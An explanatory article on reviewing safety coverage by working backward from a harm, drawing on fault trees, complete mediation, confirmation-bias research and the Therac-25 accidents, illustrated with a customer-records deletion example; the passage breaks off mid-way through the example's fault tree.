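# Checking safety coverage by working backward from the harm

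## What are a guard, the harm it guards against, and a path between them?

Backward mapping is a method for reviewing the design of a system that must not do a particular kind of damage. The reviewer starts from the damage, lists every path by which the system could cause it, and checks that something would block each path in time. "Backward mapping" is just a convenient label for the practice, which has several names because it developed in both computer security and safety engineering, and people in each field named the part they needed most.

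A *guard* is a mechanism meant to prevent a stated harm. For example, an interlock keeps a factory press from closing while its cage door is open, a mail filter holds back infected attachments, and a bank makes a second clerk sign a large transfer. The harm has to be stated because nobody can tell whether a guard is good enough until someone has written down what it must prevent. People usually review a guard by starting with the mechanism and trying it to see whether it works, rather than by starting with the harm.

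### A company, its customer records and a Delete button

The remaining terms are easier to explain with an example. A company keeps one record per customer, containing their address, orders and payments. Its one rule about these records is that it must not permanently lose one without a second employee's approval. A database holds one copy of each record, and employees work on the records through a staff website.

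Each customer's page on the website has a Delete button. When an employee presses it, the website files a request and shows it to a second employee, who can approve or refuse. If the second employee approves, the website sends the database a delete command, and the database erases the record. If the second employee refuses or never answers, the website sends nothing and the record stays.

In this example, the harm is the permanent loss of a record that no second employee agreed to delete. A record that disappears from the website but remains in the database is a nuisance, but it doesn't count as this harm. Neither does a deletion that two employees agreed on and later regretted.

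The guard is the approval step as a whole: the request, the screen on which the second employee sees it, and the rule about who counts as a second employee. The *check* is much smaller. It is the single decision that a guard makes, at one place in the system, to allow or refuse. Here that place is the point in the website's code where the program looks for an approval and then sends the delete command or withholds it. (Some guards make several checks in several places. This one makes one.)

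The *guarded operation* is the last operation before the harm, after which nothing in the system can prevent it. For this company, it is the database erasing the record. Until then somebody could still step in, but afterwards there is no copy to restore. The company attached its guard to a button on a website, but pressing that button is not the guarded operation, because the loss happens in the database.

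A *path* is a sequence of steps by which the system can get from an ordinary starting point to the harm. An ordinary starting point is any state the system might be in on a normal working day, such as an employee being logged in to the website. One path runs from there through the customer's page, the Delete button, the request and the delete command to the erasure. This counts as a path even though the approval step stands in the way, because the reviewer has to list every path that would end in the harm if nothing blocked it, and only then ask what, if anything, blocks each one. Leaving out paths that already have a check would assume the coverage that the review is meant to test.

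A *covered path* is a path on which an adequate check must run, and can refuse, before the harm occurs. A safeguard can look like protection and still fail this definition. If the website accepted an approval from the same employee, logged in under a second account, the check would run but would be inadequate. If the website skipped the check whenever a manager pressed the button, the check would usually run, but the definition requires it to run every time. If the website erased the record at once and sent the second employee a notice, that employee would learn of the loss but could not refuse it.

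### Two questions about the same system

In *forward reasoning*, a reviewer starts from a check, such as the approval step, and asks what it stops. The approval step stops an employee who presses Delete from erasing a record alone. A tester can confirm this in a few minutes by pressing the button, declining the request from another account, and checking that the record is still in the database.

The other question is "What could cause this harm, and what stops each cause?" It starts from a lost record and does not mention the approval step. The reviewer answers it by listing the causes and writing beside each one the check that stops it, if there is one. The Delete button is one entry, with the approval check beside it. The reviewer is looking for other causes that have no check beside them.

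Both questions are worth asking. A company should test its approval step, and doing so is forward reasoning. But the first answer is a claim about one check, while the second is a claim about every path, so a single uncovered path makes the second claim false however well the check performs. Reviewers go wrong when they take an answer to the first question for an answer to the second.

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder gave a small example of the second question. They asked whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could gain access to a certain file, X. Checking whether O'Hara has permission to use the file is not enough, because O'Hara may have the power to change its permissions, or to change who can change them, and so on up. Each of these powers gives O'Hara a longer path to the file. On the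 longer paths, the check on file X still runs and correctly lets O'Hara in, because O'Hara now has permission. A reviewer who examined only that check would find nothing wrong with it.

### The security origin: a check on every access

In computer security, the idea took shape in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but the computers on the market could not keep them apart. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that the Air Force commissioned. The panel assumed a malicious user who already had a legitimate account and could write and run programs. In the panel's view, existing controls were meant to contain accidents, and designers had added protective techniques piecemeal. As a result, nobody could determine which parts of an operating system needed a control,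 or whether all of those parts had one.

The panel's answer was the *reference monitor*, a concept in which the system checks every reference by a program to any other program, data or device against a list of the references that program may make. Anderson pictured the list as a table, borrowed from a paper by Graham and Denning of the same year, with a row for each user or program that makes requests and a column for each thing requested. Each cell holds the permitted uses, such as reading or writing. The hardware and software that do the checking are the *reference validation mechanism*. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, to always run, and to be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely, because otherwise they cannot know that it meets the first two requirements.

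The second requirement is an early form of the covered path. Anderson illustrated it with the HIS 635, a computer of the time, and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware component called the bounds register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system's supervisor for tasks such as reading and writing files, and most of GCOS III ran in a privileged state in which the hardware suspended the bounds check. While the supervisor worked on a user's behalf, it was in effect an extension of that user's program, running without the check.

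Anderson argued that GCOS III itself could not be relied on as the validation mechanism, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and penetration exercises against it had succeeded. So the bounds register could work exactly as designed and still leave other users' memory exposed. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every other system then on sale.

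Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second requirement into a general design principle they called *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. It is one of their eight principles for designing protection, and they described it as the primary underpinning of a protection system when designers apply it systematically. Of the consequences they drew from it, the most important for backward mapping is that it forces a system-wide view of access control, covering initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. An access during a repair counts as much as any other, though designers thinking about a check tend to picture only normal operation.

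The principle also applies over time. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because a person's authority may have changed since. A system that keeps such results has to update them systematically whenever the authority changes. Otherwise, a path can have a check on it and still be unguarded, because the check relies on an outdated result.

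The principle is still in use, and current guidance includes it as an instruction to reviewers. MITRE, a non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, in which *CWE-638* covers products that do not use complete mediation. Part of the listed remedy is to identify all the code paths that might access a sensitive resource. This is backward mapping, although the entry does not use that term, and it starts from the resource instead of the harm.

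Anderson's concept is narrower, because it concerns what programs may refer to inside a computer. Anderson assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, that locks and procedures protect the building and the storage media, that the communication lines are safe, and that the hardware works. Someone who begins with a harm cannot make these assumptions, because a customer's record could be lost if any one of them turned out to be false.

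### The safety origin: start from the accident

By then, safety engineers had been working backward from harms for about a decade. Their tool was the *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes. According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns developed it at Bell Telephone Laboratories around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Other accounts give 1962, and the Bell report that introduced the technique is dated 15 September 1962. Boeing, which was responsible for putting together the missile system's analysis, reprinted part of that report in its instructions to contractors, the *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*.

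The Bell engineers had to find out how well a complicated chain of electronics protected against an accidental launch. They explained their approach using a household hot-water tank, where the unwanted event is a burst. The tank bursts only if the relief valve fails and the heat stays on because the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve has failed. The engineers worked backward from the burst to find which parts mattered and in what combination.

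They also defined the harm, an accidental launch, as any ignition of the missile's first stage, and divided it into cases. In one, the missile ignites with the silo still closed and explodes inside it. In another, the silo opens too, but some step of a proper launch is missing. In the worst, everything happens as it would in a real launch. Faults in the equipment that sequenced the launch were associated mostly with an explosion in the silo, while faults in the data-processing equipment were associated almost entirely with a full launch. An engineer who had considered only one of these harms would therefore have examined a different set of parts.

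Boeing's plan for the Minuteman also contains an early guarded operation, though it doesn't use that term. The final launch sequence was irreversible once it had begun (the analysts' method excluded any fault that might happen to cancel it). Boeing's sample tree showed three ways an accidental launch could happen. A fault could start the sequence from the beginning. A fault could also start it partway through, if other failures had already produced the effects of the skipped steps. Or random failures could open the silo and ignite the engine without the sequence running at all. A check on the order to begin the sequence would not prevent this last kind of launch, because no such order occurs.

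Boeing later applied the technique to aircraft. Its guide for designers and managers, *Fault Tree for Safety*, tells the analyst to define the "most undesired event" first and then work out how the system could cause it. The system includes the people who operate and maintain it. This was broader than the Minuteman plan, which had defined a fault as a malfunction from any cause except human intervention. The technique spread to other industries, including nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981). IEEE's overview page, *Fault Tree Analysis*, lists an international standard for the technique, IEC 61025, and notes that many safety frameworks now require its use.

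The two origins fit together well, but they differ in the kind of cause they assume. The Minuteman analysts assumed that failures happen at random, so they could calculate probabilities and drop a cause from the tree when its probability was small enough to neglect. Anderson's panel assumed an opponent, who can arrange for two unlikely things to happen together. A path that is negligible in a missile silo may therefore be the obvious one to a thief. The company's rule about customer records doesn't distinguish between a careless employee and a dishonest one, so a reviewer who applies the rule as written has to list the paths open to both.

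## Why does reasoning from the check overstate what is covered?

A tester who presses Delete fifty times, and finds the record still there after every refusal, has good evidence that the approval check works when it runs. But repeating this test, however many times, can't show whether a record can be lost without the check running.

Call an event an *attempt* if it would end in the harm unless something stopped it. The check works if every attempt that reaches it fails, and nothing gets round the check if every attempt reaches it. If both are true, every attempt fails and the harm can't happen. But either can be true without the other. If the website sent every deletion through the check but treated any reply as an approval, nothing would get round the check, but the check wouldn't stop any deletions. The check could also work perfectly while an old nightly job that clears out inactive customers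 sends delete commands straight to the database.

On the morning after that job erases a thousand records, it is still true that the check works. None of the thousand attempts reached it, so it failed on none of them. The same would be true of a check that never ran at all. (Logicians call such a claim vacuously true.)

People seldom make this mistake explicitly. It usually comes from a sentence like "the approval step stops unapproved deletions", which a tester writes about the deletions in the test and a manager takes to mean all deletions.

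### Why the gap stays hidden

Ordinary testing doesn't expose the gap because a tester has to send the approval check a request to see what it does, so every test case follows a path that leads to the check. More cases, with other browsers and other employees, add evidence about that same path. Even tests that exercise every line of the check's code would miss the nightly job, which runs without going through the check.

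The check's logs have the same limit. Suppose the website records 2,000 deletion requests in a year, second employees refuse 140 of them, and all 140 records survive. Someone might then calculate a failure rate of zero. But both numbers count only requests made through the website, so they leave out the nightly job's deletions. Finding those deletions requires a record that doesn't depend on the check, such as the database's own list of what it erased.

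A missing check also causes no trouble for the people using the system. Saltzer (1974) made this point in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*. The first protection principle of Multics, a large shared computer system at MIT, was to start from no access and list who may have it, instead of starting from access and listing who may not. One reason was that designers of a large system will think too little about some of the objects. Another was that a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which Saltzer called "a failure which may go unnoticed", while a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and they notice quickly.

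Multics broke the principle in one place. An owner could share a file with a whole project and add an entry to exclude one member, such as Smith. Saltzer admitted that this risked undetected errors, but kept the feature because the alternative was to list every member except Smith. If the entry were wrong and let Smith in, nobody, including Smith, would have a reason to report it.

A missing check is the extreme case. If the approval step began refusing every deletion, an employee trying to remove a duplicate record would complain within the hour, but no employee will ever complain that the nightly job runs without approval. The faults a company hears about are therefore mostly on paths that already have a check, and fixing them can feel like steady progress on the guard as a whole.

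### Testing where the answer should be yes

The way people test their own ideas makes this worse. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them the numbers fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and Wason said whether it fitted. He told them to announce a rule only once they felt highly confident of it.

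The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong rule was numbers going up by twos. A student with that idea would try 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18, hear each time that the numbers fitted, and grow more certain. But every set that goes up by twos is also in increasing order, so trying more of them could not have revealed the mistake, while a set like 1, 2, 3 would have revealed it at once.

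The six successful students wrote down eight sets on average before announcing a rule, and the 22 others fewer than four. Fifteen of the 22 never tried a set that conflicted with any reason they had given so far. After Wason rejected a student's rule, the next set the student tried still fitted that rule in more than half the cases.

Wason explained the logic with a medical example that closely parallels the case of guards. Suppose that whenever doctors induce a deficit of some substance in the blood, a certain symptom appears. That shows the deficit is enough to cause the symptom. To check whether anything else causes it, the doctors have to look for patients who have the symptom without the deficit. Likewise, the company has to look for lost records that never went through the approval step.

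Later psychologists often cited this result as evidence of a general bias toward confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this was too harsh. They said people use a *positive test strategy*, which means examining cases where they expect to find the thing they are interested in, or where they know it occurred. They then used mathematical analysis, not an experiment, to work out when this strategy is a sensible way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong.

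Checking the cases a theory picks out is often the better way to find its errors. Suppose a theory about which stars have planets picks out about the right number of stars, a fraction *p* of the total. The theory can fail because a star it picks out has no planets, or because a star it leaves out has some. By Klayman and Ha's equations, checking a star it picks out is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to expose an error as checking one it leaves out. If one star in a hundred has planets, it is 99 times as likely.

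The strategy fails when the hypothesis covers only some of the true cases, as Wason had deliberately arranged. Reviewers of guards are often in that position by accident. The reviewer thinks of the operations that go through the Delete button, but other operations can also lose a record. Every operation that goes through the button can lose a record, so trying more of them never reveals the operations the reviewer missed.

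Klayman and Ha also compared two ways of finding errors of that kind, and their comparison comes close to an argument for backward mapping. Suppose the company's system has 1,000 kinds of operation, ten of which can lose a record, and that six of those ten, and no other operations, go through the button. A reviewer could pick from the 994 operations that don't involve the button and check whether each can lose a record. Four of them can, so each pick has about a 0.4% chance of finding one. Or the reviewer could start from a way a record was lost and check whether it went through the button. Four of the ten did not, so each pick has a 40% chance. Klayman and Ha showed that starting from the known cases has this advantage in general when the thing in question is uncommon, and they noted that meteorologists already study tornadoes this way.

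To work backward from the harm, the reviewer needs some losses to start from. A company that has never lost a record has to work out from the design how it could lose one, which is harder than picking from a list.

How a person frames the problem seems to matter too. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues, who used Wason's rule but told students that each set of numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED", instead of saying that it did or didn't fit. Students did much better, although the logic was the same, because they treated MED as a rule of its own and looked for examples of it. Asking what could lose a record may help a reviewer in the same way, because it turns "everything that isn't the Delete button" into a named category the reviewer can search for.

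There is also evidence that people test a claim better when they did not come up with it. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to think them up. This suggests that someone other than the guard's designer should do the review. But the participants in all these experiments were students solving puzzles, not engineers responsible for real systems, so the results show only that the mistake is easy to make. It is a mistake on logical grounds, regardless of the psychological evidence.

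### What a missing path does to the numbers

The gap can be large even when the check is very good. Suppose a check refuses 99% of the harmful attempts that reach it, but only 60% of harmful attempts do. It then stops 0.60 × 0.99, or 59.4%, of all harmful attempts. The table shows how that share changes when the company improves one number or the other.

| Attempts that reach the check | Of those, refused | Stopped overall | Harms per 1,000 attempts |
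|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 59.4% | 406 |
| 60% | 99.9% | 59.94% | about 401 |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 400 |
| 80% | 99% | 79.2% | 208 |

Improving the check from 99% to 99.9% means removing nine tenths of its errors, which can take years, and it prevents about five more harms in every 1,000 attempts. Even a perfect check would prevent only six more than the current one. Sending another fifth of the attempts through the current check would prevent 198 more.

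The company can easily measure the 99%, the share of attempts reaching the check that it stops, from the check's tests and logs. The 60%, the share of all attempts that reach the check, is harder to measure because the company would have to know about the attempts that never reached it. A manager who quotes the 99% as the company's level of protection has assumed, probably without noticing, that every attempt reaches the check.

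All these figures are also averages over a particular mix of attempts, and that mix is not a fixed property of the system. Let *w* be the share of attempts that take a given path and *f* the fraction of those that get through. Accidents land on paths more or less by chance, so their overall failure rate is the sum of *w* × *f* over all the paths. But someone who chooses the path can take the one with the largest *f*, which is 1 if any path is uncovered.

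A dishonest employee who knows about an uncovered path succeeds every time, whether the check stops 99% or 99.9% of what reaches it, and whether it covers 60% or 80% of ordinary attempts. Covering more paths may make the employee search longer, but it reduces their success rate only if the check covers every path they can find and use.

The mix can shift without any dishonesty. Saltzer warned that if a single administrator has to make too many protection decisions, they become a bottleneck and users develop habits that bypass them. If approvals take two days, the company's employees will find out which jobs delete records without approval. In the 1980s, the operators of a radiation machine changed the mix by getting faster at typing.

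### The Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. Eleven machines went into service, five in the United States and six in Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), compiled from lawsuits and government agency files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so some of what happened inside AECL remains unknown.

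The machine had two modes. In electron mode, it treated shallow tissue with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, the beam struck a target that produced X-rays, and a filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much that this mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. The equipment for each mode sat on a turntable, which rotated the right set into the beam. A third position, for aiming, held a mirror, and the operator used ordinary light instead of the beam.

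The harm to prevent was a powerful beam reaching a patient with the wrong equipment in its path. The guarded operation was switching on the beam. The machine had an automatic shut-off, but it triggered only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. By then the patient could already have received the overdose.

On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. The computer was added for convenience, and the hardware could work safely without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer, left out some of those protections, and relied on software for much of what they had done. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly from older Therac code. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that it had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned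 him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use, which is evidence about the paths through the software that users happened to take.

AECL had done a backward analysis in March 1983, in the form of a fault tree. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They also assumed that software doesn't wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as stray radiation. The tree did contain a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of one in 100 billion, and another for selecting the wrong mode, with a probability of four in a billion. The report gave no justification for either figure.

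Here the analysts correctly started from the harm and worked back to the computer, but under it they listed only hardware faults, even though the machine relied on its software for safety. The missing software faults were hard to notice because the fault tree already had a box for the computer, with a probability in it. Experiments have found that people are poor at noticing what a fault tree omits, and a very small probability makes a branch look complete.

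### A better switch, and a claim about the whole machine

The first known overdose was in June 1985 at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia. The patient felt a burning heat and eventually lost her breast and the use of her arm. The clinic's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a typical treatment is about 200). Soon after the accident, he asked AECL whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam. Three days later, the company's engineers told him that it could not.

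In July, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and the same thing happened again, until it had happened five times. An AECL technician later estimated the patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the three small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer, and found that a single failed switch could make that signal ambiguous. It redesigned the signal to tolerate one failure and had the software check that the turntable was moving when it should be. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

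This was forward reasoning. AECL made one check, on turntable position, more reliable and presented the result as a gain in the safety of the machine. Even if the switches had become 100,000 times more reliable, the risk of an overdose could have fallen by that factor only if bad switches had accounted for at least 99.999% of it. AECL had no basis for thinking they did. In its final report on the accident, it said it could not be firm about the cause. Leveson and Turner think the Hamilton overdose was probably caused by a software error.

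A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a device to verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. The Canadian regulator asked AECL to install one, but AECL didn't do so at the time.

The claim also discouraged people from looking further. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. AECL wrote to the hospital that the machine could not have caused the burns, and gave two pages of technical reasons. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had added safety devices and promised an improvement of five orders of magnitude. The staff x-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

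### Two faults in the software

In March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up, corrected it, and returned to the bottom of the screen. The screen showed that the machine was ready. When she switched on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units of radiation out of the 202 she had asked for. She pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within a month.

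After the operator entered the mode and reached the bottom of the screen, the software began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. A timing routine ran once per magnet and was supposed to detect any corrections the operator made during that time. But it checked for them only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run, so it missed any correction made after that. Meanwhile, a separate part of the program read the corrected mode and turned the turntable to match. This left the turntable in position for electrons while the beam was still set for X-rays. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, nothing in the software compared the two.

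A slow typist would not have triggered the fault. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the first accident and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised with the operator until he could make the correction fast enough to bring up Malfunction 54 at will. He then had to explain to AECL that the fault depended on typing speed.

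One check did run at Tyler, and it made things worse. The machine measured the dose with ion chambers, which detect radiation passing through them. The concentrated beam saturated the chambers, so they gave a low reading, and the operator pressed the key to proceed because the reading was low. She had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. Counting the mechanisms is the simplest form of forward reasoning, and it doesn't show what any of them would do if the beam were too strong to measure.

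The Therac-20 had the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, and then the tripping stopped for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the physicist there, Frank Borger, worked out that the students' odd ways of editing triggered the fault. The Therac-20's separate circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance. When AECL left those circuits out of the Therac-25, it also removed the only thing that would have revealed the fault without hurting anyone.

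AECL immediately responded to the Tyler overdoses by having hospitals remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. This blocked one path to an overdose, but in January 1987 a patient in Yakima received an overdose through a different one.

This time the operator had been using the turntable's aiming position. Before treatment, the software ran a setup routine several hundred times while it waited for everything to be ready, and each run added one to a counter. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. But the counter could hold only values up to 255, so every 256th run returned it to zero. The operator gave the command to set the turntable just as this happened, so the software skipped the check and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror still in place. AECL's measurements suggested that the patient had received 8,000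 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He died in April from complications related to the overdose.

The check on turntable position worked correctly when it ran, but the software skipped it on one pass in every 256. The improved switches made no difference, because on that pass the software did not act on the position they reported. A path counts as covered only if the check runs every time.

### What finally went between the beam and the patient

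AECL fixed the counter by setting it to a constant instead of adding to it. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no longer accepted such repairs as enough. In an internal memo in February 1987, an FDA director wrote that AECL's plan could reasonably be expected to correct the faults it was meant to address, but that he could not say he was reasonably confident about the safety of the entire system. The agency declared the machine defective and had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment.

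The final plan, in July 1987, added hardware protection. A circuit independent of the software would shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong, whichever software fault had caused it, including faults that nobody had found yet. But the circuit relied on the ion chambers, and in the aiming position there was no ion chamber in the beam. The plan therefore also prevented the beam from coming on if the turntable was in the aiming position or between positions, and another interlock made sure that the target and filter were in place for X-rays. Operators also got an independent indicator of the turntable's position, nearly two years after the Hamilton consultant had recommended one.

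The FDA also required a new safety analysis, which included software in its fault trees. AECL gave every kind of software failure the same rate, which Leveson and Turner compare to assuming that every part of a car fails equally often. The analysis still found four potentially hazardous subsystems that the previous version of the repair plan had not covered, including beam shut-off and beam energy selection, and it led to ten more hardware changes. Even with a poor estimate of software failure rates, it was far more useful than the 1983 analysis, which left software out.

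Leveson and Turner insist that the accidents had many causes, including poor software engineering and AECL's failure to follow up the reports it received, so forward reasoning alone is not to blame. The case is also unusual in involving mistakes in the code. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come instead from errors in the requirements, such as omissions. That makes the general problem harder, since a tester who checks a program against its requirements will not notice that a check is missing if the requirements never mentioned it.

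Hardware protection is not automatically independent either. Leveson returned to the subject decades later in *The Therac-25* and observed that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. If the same software can also cause the harm, a single fault can switch on the beam and disable the backup, so a reviewer who counts the backup as a second check overstates the coverage.

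## How do you list every path to the harm?

AECL's 1983 fault tree started from the harm but left out the software faults that later killed patients. The analyst also has to work down from the harm without skipping anything, and most of the technique consists of doing that.

A reviewer writes down the harm and finds the guarded operations, which are the last operations before it. For each one, the reviewer lists the immediate causes and notes whether any one of them is enough (OR) or several have to occur together (AND). The reviewer then does the same for each cause until every branch ends in an event the system does not control, such as an employee's decision to press a button. The result is a fault tree, which shows the paths to the harm when read from the bottom up.

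So far, the company with the customer records has kept a single copy of each record. Suppose it now also backs up the whole database every night and keeps each backup for 30 days.

### Writing down the harm

It is better to describe the harm by its effect on the world, which here is the permanent loss of a record that no second employee agreed to delete. If the company instead names an action, such as "an unapproved deletion", a reviewer will look for things called "delete" and may miss a tool that merges duplicate records. Merging also removes a record, but the people who use the tool don't think of it as deleting anything.

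In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give similar advice for another method, STPA. They tell analysts not to mention particular components or causes, such as "brake failure" or "human error", when stating a loss or the dangerous condition that leads to it, because doing so makes less obvious causes easy to overlook. They also warn against the word "unsafe". An analyst can work back from a statement that two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, but a statement that an aircraft "experiences unsafe flight" records only that something bad happens. "Improper loss of data" would be just as useless to the company.

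The analyst should also write down the starting conditions. *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop* (Thomas, 2015) puts this step at the beginning of the process, along with defining the harm. In the company's case, it is an ordinary working day, and the record is in both the database and last night's backup.

### Finding the guarded operations

When the company had one copy of each record, the guarded operation was the database erasing it. With backups, somebody can restore an erased record, so the erasure may no longer be the last step. The loss becomes permanent once the record is gone from the database and from every backup. Either removal can come last, so removing the record and removing the backup are now both guarded operations.

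Often the record will be lost before its backups are. Nobody notices, and about 30 days later the backup system deletes the last copy that contained it, in its routine nightly clean-up. After that nothing can prevent the harm, but few people would think of putting a guard on that step.

To find the guarded operations, a reviewer asks where the valuable thing physically is and what can change it there. The website's features are a poor guide. Most databases have several commands that remove records, including some that empty or replace a whole table (which holds all the records of one kind) without naming any particular record. A reviewer who searched the company's programs only for the command that the Delete button sends would miss the other commands.

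### Taking one step at a time

Vesely and colleagues insist that the analyst look for the immediate causes of each event and leave the underlying ones for later, a rule sometimes known as "Think Small". They illustrate it with five components. A sends a signal to B and C, which each pass it to D, and D passes it to E. D needs only one of the two signals. The unwanted event is that E gets no signal.

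The immediate cause is that D sent no signal. Either D received a signal and failed to pass it on, or D received none. An analyst who skips straight to "no input to D" misses the first possibility, a fault in D itself.

The analyst then moves down to D, which gets no signal only if B and C both send nothing. B sends nothing if it has a fault of its own or gets nothing from A, and the same is true of C. So A appears under both B and C, and a fault in A alone would leave E without a signal, even though B and C looked like backups for each other.

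A record disappears from the company's database when the database runs a command that removes it. The next question is which programs can send such a command. The website is only one of them, and its approval step doesn't cover the others. A reviewer in a hurry may likewise be tempted to answer that an employee got past the approval step, which would leave out every other program.

In a fault tree, AND and OR differ in more than the number of causes they require. Each entry under an OR is a more specific version of the event above it. For example, under "valve is closed", Vesely and colleagues list a valve closed by a hardware failure, one closed by human error, and one closed for testing. The entries under an AND are different events that together cause the one above. For example, a plant loses its on-site direct current only if both diesel generators and the battery fail, and none of those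 failures is itself a loss of all the current.

Each entry under an OR should be a version of the event above it. If an entry is a cause of that event instead, an AND is probably missing. Suppose the company's reviewer wrote "an employee merges two records" directly under "a record is permanently lost". A merge causes permanent loss only if the company also has no usable backup, and the reviewer has left out that condition.

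An AND makes the harm look unlikely because several things have to go wrong, so the reviewer should ask whether those failures are independent. Thomas describes a tank with two relief valves, where the operator was to open the second if the first stayed shut. A console light was meant to show that the first valve had opened, but it was wired to show that power had reached the valve. One day the light came on, the valve stayed shut and the tank exploded. The safety analysis had relied on both valves being unlikely to fail at once. Nobody had examined the wiring, which could hide the first valve's failure and so keep the operator from opening the second.

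Vesely and colleagues handle such connections by having the analyst write the second event as one that happens *given* the first. At the company, if a bad import removes 5,000 customers, calls will start coming in the next morning, long before the backups expire. But if an employee wrongly merges two customers, one of them may not get in touch for months. "The backups expire before anyone notices" is therefore much more likely given a merge than given an import, and a single probability for it would be wrong for both.

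### Places to look

Small steps lead the reviewer to the right question: which programs can remove a record? To answer it, the reviewer has to search, and it helps to know which kinds of path people commonly miss. The table lists six prompts and what the reviewer finds with each one at the company.

| Prompt | Question | What the company finds |
|---|---|---|
| A second interface | Can people change the same thing from another screen or program? | A page for merging duplicate customers |
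| Bulk operations | Does anything change many items at once? | An import that replaces the whole customer table |
| Maintenance tools | What do staff use when the normal screens aren't enough? | A script that support engineers run on the database |
| Scheduled jobs | What runs with nobody present? | A nightly purge of inactive customers |
| Cascading effects | Does removing one thing remove others that depend on it? | Closing a parent account, which removes its branches' records |
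| Changed settings | Could a setting make a harmless operation harmful? | The retention setting, which tells the purge how long to keep a customer |

The last prompt is easy to skip, since changing a setting doesn't immediately remove anything. An employee who shortens the retention period from seven years to seven months sees a message that the change was saved. That night, the scheduled purge deletes the records older than seven months. The setting and the purge are parts of the same path, and a reviewer could find it by starting from either one.

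Some organizations publish lists of this sort for their own products. Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs in containers, which are isolated packages, across a group of machines known as a cluster. Requests normally enter the cluster through a component called the API server, which logs them and can refuse them. The Kubernetes documentation has a page, revised in January 2026, on ways to change a cluster without going through those controls. It has four categories:

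- static Pods, which are groups of containers that a machine starts from its own local files or from a web address
- the kubelet API, a direct connection to the program that manages containers on each machine
- the etcd API, a direct connection to the database that holds the cluster's data
- the container runtime socket, a local connection to the software that runs the containers

Most of these are second interfaces, and static Pods are closer to a changed setting. A list like this saves a reviewer a lot of work, but it covers less than backward mapping does because it includes only ways around one check, the API server. Someone with too much authority could still do damage by sending a request through the API server, and a reviewer who started from the damage would have to list that path as well.

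### The company's tree

Put together, the company's answers form this tree:

- A customer's record is permanently lost, and no second employee agreed to it. This requires both of the following (AND):
  - The database removes the record without a second employee's approval. Any one of these is enough (OR):
    - The website sends the Delete button's command without an approval.
    - An employee merges two records as duplicates, and the website removes one.
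    - A bulk import replaces the customer table, and the new table lacks the record.
    - A support engineer runs a script that removes the record.
    - An employee closes a parent account, and the database removes the records under it.
    - Someone shortens the retention period, and the nightly purge removes the record.
  - The company has no usable backup of the record. Either of these is enough (OR):
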